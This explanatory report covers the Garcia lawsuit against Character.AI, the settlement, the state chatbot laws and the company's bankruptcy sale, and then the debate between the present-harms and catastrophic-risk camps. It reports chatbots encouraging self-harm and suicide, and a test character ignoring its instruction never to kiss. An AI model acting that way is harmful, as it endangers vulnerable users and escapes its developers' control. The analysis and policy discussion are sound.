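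Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." She did not hold that it was unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again later with evidence. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism is partly fair because she said little about why ordinary English sentences would not communicate ideas to readers, but the company had given her analogies instead of an argument.

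Conway also ruled narrowly on product liability. She held that Character.AI was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to "ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects she listed included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but some have treated an app's design as one. Conway cited a Florida case in which a person struck by a Lyft driver blamed the distracting design of Lyft's app.

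This line would have been hard to apply at trial, because a jury would have had to separate the harm done by the design from the harm done by the words. A mannerism such as "Uhm" is the result of a design decision, but it is also part of what the character says. The same is true of a model's tendency to stay in a romantic role with a suicidal child, which was probably the most dangerous thing about the app.

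Conway also found that the company owed its users a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She kept Google in the case on the theories that it had supplied a defective component and that it had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a defective product. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not extreme enough under Florida law and was aimed at Sewell, not his mother.

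The founders renewed their objection that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia's lawyers replied with a declaration from Timnit Gebru about her 2020 warning that programs mimicking humans risked "extreme harms." Gebru is a former leader of Google's ethical AI team and a prominent voice in the present-harms camp.

### Settlement without a verdict

In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, Google and the other defendants on undisclosed terms, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Families in four similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York settled at the same time. Garcia's lawyers had filed the Texas case in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors, according to AEI, a policy institute.

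The two sides in Garcia's case had been due to keep gathering evidence until May 2026, but they settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, whether the app was defective or whether its output was speech. The settlement is little evidence on any of those questions, because a company may settle a case it expects to win just to avoid a trial. Conway's order remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

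Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more such cases, but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope." More cases did follow, and the ruling may have prompted some of them, although lawyers might have brought many anyway.

### New limits and more lawsuits

Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it did so by November 25. The ban stopped minors from having the kind of conversation at the center of Garcia's suit, provided that the company could tell who was a minor. Minors could still use more structured features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

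New York enacted a law on the safety of companion chatbots in May 2025, and California followed in October, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243. The California law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

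People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without first persuading a judge that an app is a product. But the law does not ban companion chatbots for minors, and its special protections depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. In a case like Sewell's, the suicide procedure would probably matter more than the reminders, since he seems to have been deeply attached to a character whatever he believed about it.

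Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that passages of the lawsuit made public in October allege that the company's chatbots encouraged users to harm or starve themselves. The conversations took place in 2025, after Garcia had sued and the company had announced its first safety features for teenagers. If the conversations are genuine, those features did not work reliably. The state says some of the users were children but does not give the ages of those in its examples. Oberoi could not get the app to behave the same way in October 2026, which is mildly reassuring, though one reporter's attempt cannot rule out rare failures.

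Other families have sued the makers of general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, several of them over suicides. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his son's death, which followed long conversations with Gemini.

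These suits extend Garcia's theory to general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI sold relationships with characters, so its human-like design was easy to present as the defect. People use ChatGPT and Gemini for homework and office work, so the plaintiffs have to show that emotional dependence was a foreseeable result of the design, even though the products did not advertise it. The Gavalas case also involves an adult, so age checks would not have helped.

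### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its bankruptcy to high development costs.

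The lawsuits were therefore not the only cause of the company's troubles. It was already losing large sums in 2024, according to Garcia's complaint, which put operating costs at $30 million a month and revenue from about 139,000 subscribers at roughly $1.4 million a month. Those are a plaintiff's estimates, and the company reportedly stopped building its own models after the Google deal, which should have lowered its costs. But with a gap that large, it needed either new investors or far more paying users. Lawsuits and the loss of open-ended chat for teenagers presumably made both harder to find.

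Character.AI held a bankruptcy auction on December 1 and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that about $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims the company holds and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

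The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, worried about users' conversations, set nine conditions for handling user data in the sale of Character.AI. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract offered to bidders. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, urged the court to pause the sale until it could establish how the company built its models and whether the company had any right to the data. Character.AI says the buyer will keep running the app and that users' data will transfer only so that they can keep their accounts and chats. It also says no accounts or associated data of users under 18 will transfer.

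That last promise does not fully answer Jones's objection, because the sale includes the models, and leaving out children's accounts does not remove whatever the models learned from children's conversations. Garcia raised the same problem in 2024, when she asked the court to stop the company from training on her son's data.

The sale could also affect people with claims over past harm. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, those people would probably have to seek payment from what remains of the old company rather than the new owner. Kentucky's suit is in a somewhat better position because bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally lets states continue to enforce their laws, though this may not extend to collecting money. The bankruptcy court has scheduled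 a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

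## How the incidents were used in the argument over present harms and catastrophic risk

Timnit Gebru continued an argument that began before the 2024 incidents when she warned the Florida court about programs that mimic humans. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within weeks, several AI ethics researchers replied that the signers were worrying about the wrong thing.

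### The two cases

The catastrophic-risk camp argues from where the technology is heading. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the usual forecast, though he is skeptical of it, in which AI systems soon do most of the work of building better AI systems. Progress then speeds up and produces systems that are far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task and that transform the world very quickly. The camp adds that nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system would act as its makers intend.

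A catastrophic forecast can matter even if it is unlikely to come true. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction. Extinction, unlike a robocall, is not a harm that courts could compensate people for afterwards. *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price's reply to a Nature editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be before it deserves serious attention.

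People who prioritize present harms argue from damage that has already happened. Writing in Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender pointed to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, misinformation in languages other than English, and management software that underpays workers. These harms have identifiable victims, and lawmakers can act on them without agreeing on a forecast. Hanna and Bender also distrusted the forecasters, because so much AI research comes from corporate labs or industry-funded academics. Gebru has gone further, calling the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

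Part of that case looks weaker now. Hanna and Bender scoffed at a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But the main argument never depended on AI being weak. A tenant-screening program can discriminate regardless of what other programs can do, and Character.AI's model did not have to be especially capable to hold a 14-year-old's attention.

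### The distraction claim

Someone can take both present harms and catastrophic risk seriously. The two concerns compete only if caring about one leaves less attention or money for the other, which is why much of the dispute has been about the distraction claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines this as the argument that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from the harms of current systems.

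"Attention and resources" covers at least three possible effects. The public might worry less about bias or deception after hearing about extinction. Foundations and governments might move money from present harms to extinction risk, or lawmakers might spend their limited time on the wrong bills. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, made the claims about money and lawmakers in October 2023, when she said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

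A House of Lords committee in Britain concluded in early 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as disinformation and cyberattacks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

The philosopher David Thorstad has suggested that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible, which eases the pressure on them over the harm their products already do. That could happen even if the public became no less worried about that harm, so evidence about one version of the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms may be of little use in judging the others.

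### What each side made of the incidents

On deepfakes, the two camps campaigned together. On February 21, 2024, a month after the New Hampshire robocall, hundreds of people signed an open letter called *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who works on extinction risk, organized it. Bengio and Buolamwini both signed, Buolamwini four months after her remark about legislative attention. The letter asked governments to punish people who knowingly make or spread harmful deepfakes, and to require AI developers to keep their products from making them. The second demand would have suited the catastrophic-risk camp anyway, since that camp wants developers to answer for what others do with their models. That may explain some of the camp's enthusiasm without making its concern about deepfakes insincere.

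The obvious lesson of Gemini's pictures was that one of the world's leading developers could not get its model to do what it intended. Raghavan and Brin both came close to saying this. The catastrophic-risk camp made less use of this example than one might expect, and most of the public argument was about race and politics.

In March 2024 Elon Musk connected Gemini to mass death, warning that an AI programmed to pursue diversity at all costs might even kill people to achieve it. He was imagining a model that faithfully pursues a bad goal, which is nearly the opposite of Google's account of a model that misapplied a reasonable one. The incident doesn't give much support to either reading, since Google switched the feature off a day after apologizing and the model did not resist.

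The Character.AI lawsuit fits the argument about present harms best, since Garcia was suing over a death that had already happened. Gebru used it that way in her declaration to the court. The complaint also contained evidence that people worried about catastrophic risk could have used. It described a test character that ignored its instruction never to kiss anyone, which was a small failure of control in a product used by millions of people. Neither side seems to have given this much attention.

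### Does talk of extinction make people care less about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first version of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants and began on February 1, 2024, eleven days after the robocall. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

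Each participant in the three main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic, not style.

Participants in the first study then rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. The researchers realized that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third study they asked all three questions.

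The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
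| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. It did not appear to make them less worried about present harms, since only one of the seven results for immediate harm was negative. That result, a drop of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms, fell just short of statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. In the first study, the headlines raised concern about present harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing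 immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, though reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers a 10, whereas a foundation has to divide limited money and a legislature limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention.

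When the paper came out in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, who coauthored the study of 78 election deepfakes, wrote that he had been wrong to believe that warnings about catastrophic risk distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had also failed as a claim about policy, because the two camps' campaigns had often helped each other.

The limited evidence on funding also suggests that warnings about extinction did not draw support away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. Gebru's research institute also got a larger grant that month than it had in 2021, for a shorter period. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current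 harms. The groups might still have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### California's lawmakers

California offers a rare look at the third version, because in September 2024 bills from both camps reached the same governor's desk.

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the bill on catastrophic risk. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down, and could have been liable for harm. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the "critical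 harms" the bill was meant to prevent. The Assembly passed it 49–15.

SB 1047's backers included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Musk supported it. Wiener denied that it dealt with a distant future, telling KQED that it concerned "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today."

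Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first praised the legislature for its bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks," such as deepfakes and threats to the democratic process. He then objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved a high-risk setting or sensitive data.

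Newsom's veto message reads like support for the present-harms camp, but he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." His point about small models is an odd reason to reject the bill, since covering them would have made it stricter and its industry opponents wanted it weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in the catastrophic-risk camp, argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that regulating how AI is used can't work if developers are free to build unsafe systems, because nobody can enforce the limits on users or on the systems themselves.

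The legislature had passed bills on both present harms and catastrophic risk. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, and that three of them, signed in mid-September, dealt with election content. Two of the three were soon challenged in court.

AB 2839 let people sue over materially deceptive election content, such as deepfakes of candidates. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire calls. Christopher Kohls, who had made a viral parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged it in court. On October 2 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," Fortune reported. He struck it down on August 29, 2025, finding that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker," according to Daily Journal's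 *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling goal, but Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he thought the state had less restrictive ways to pursue it. The order protects only the people and companies that sued, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), but others could make the same argument if the state tried to enforce the law against them.

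AB 2655 required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez threw it out on August 5, 2025, because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. No appeals court appears to have reversed either ruling. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana also ruled for a political committee accused of breaking that state's election-deepfake law, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The FCC's case against Kramer avoided this problem because it was based on a false phone number rather than on what the fake Biden said.

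Wiener later introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, and both laws took effect on January 1, 2026.

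Free-speech law and Section 230 weakened California's protections against deepfakes far more than competition from catastrophic-risk bills did. This is evidence against the view that catastrophic risk crowds out other AI legislation, but it comes from one state, and nobody can count the present-harms bills that legislators never wrote. Crowding out might be more likely in Congress, which passes far fewer laws.

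### Kapoor and Narayanan's third position

Some researchers reject the alarm on both sides. Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, whose study found little sign that AI had transformed election deception, are just as doubtful about forecasts of superintelligence. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, describes AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not a new species beyond human control.

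*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 10, 2026) updated the argument by sorting views according to whether they take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organizations. Many AI company chiefs expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. Another group treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to keep AI from disturbing them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. They want to reform institutions and to make society better at absorbing harm, which they call the most neglected defense.

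The "normal technology" view leaves room for some of the catastrophic-risk camp's concerns. Its proponents take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the proponents' own tests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the view holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In September he argued that regulation would do better to target a fully closed loop of self-improvement than the amount of computing power used in training, which was SB 1047's test.

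*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) is the most direct reply. Neely mostly agrees, but he raises the objection that organizations in a hurry to redesign themselves may break controls they later find they needed. He answers that AI tools will arrive anyway, so doing nothing is also a choice. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, is more hostile, though she is answering the 2025 essay. She thinks calling AI normal makes its spread sound inevitable and hides the question of who holds power over it. She also says AI still does not work as advertised, which is hard to maintain about the systems of late 2026.

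Williams shares much of the skepticism, but points out that the best skeptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction of its progress. The skeptics' record on predicting capabilities is not reassuring either. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

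The obstacles argument works well for the 2024 election deepfakes, which still had to reach voters willing to believe them. It works less well for Character.AI, because no hospital, employer or regulator had to change its procedures before Sewell Setzer could use the app, and his therapist did not know he was using it.
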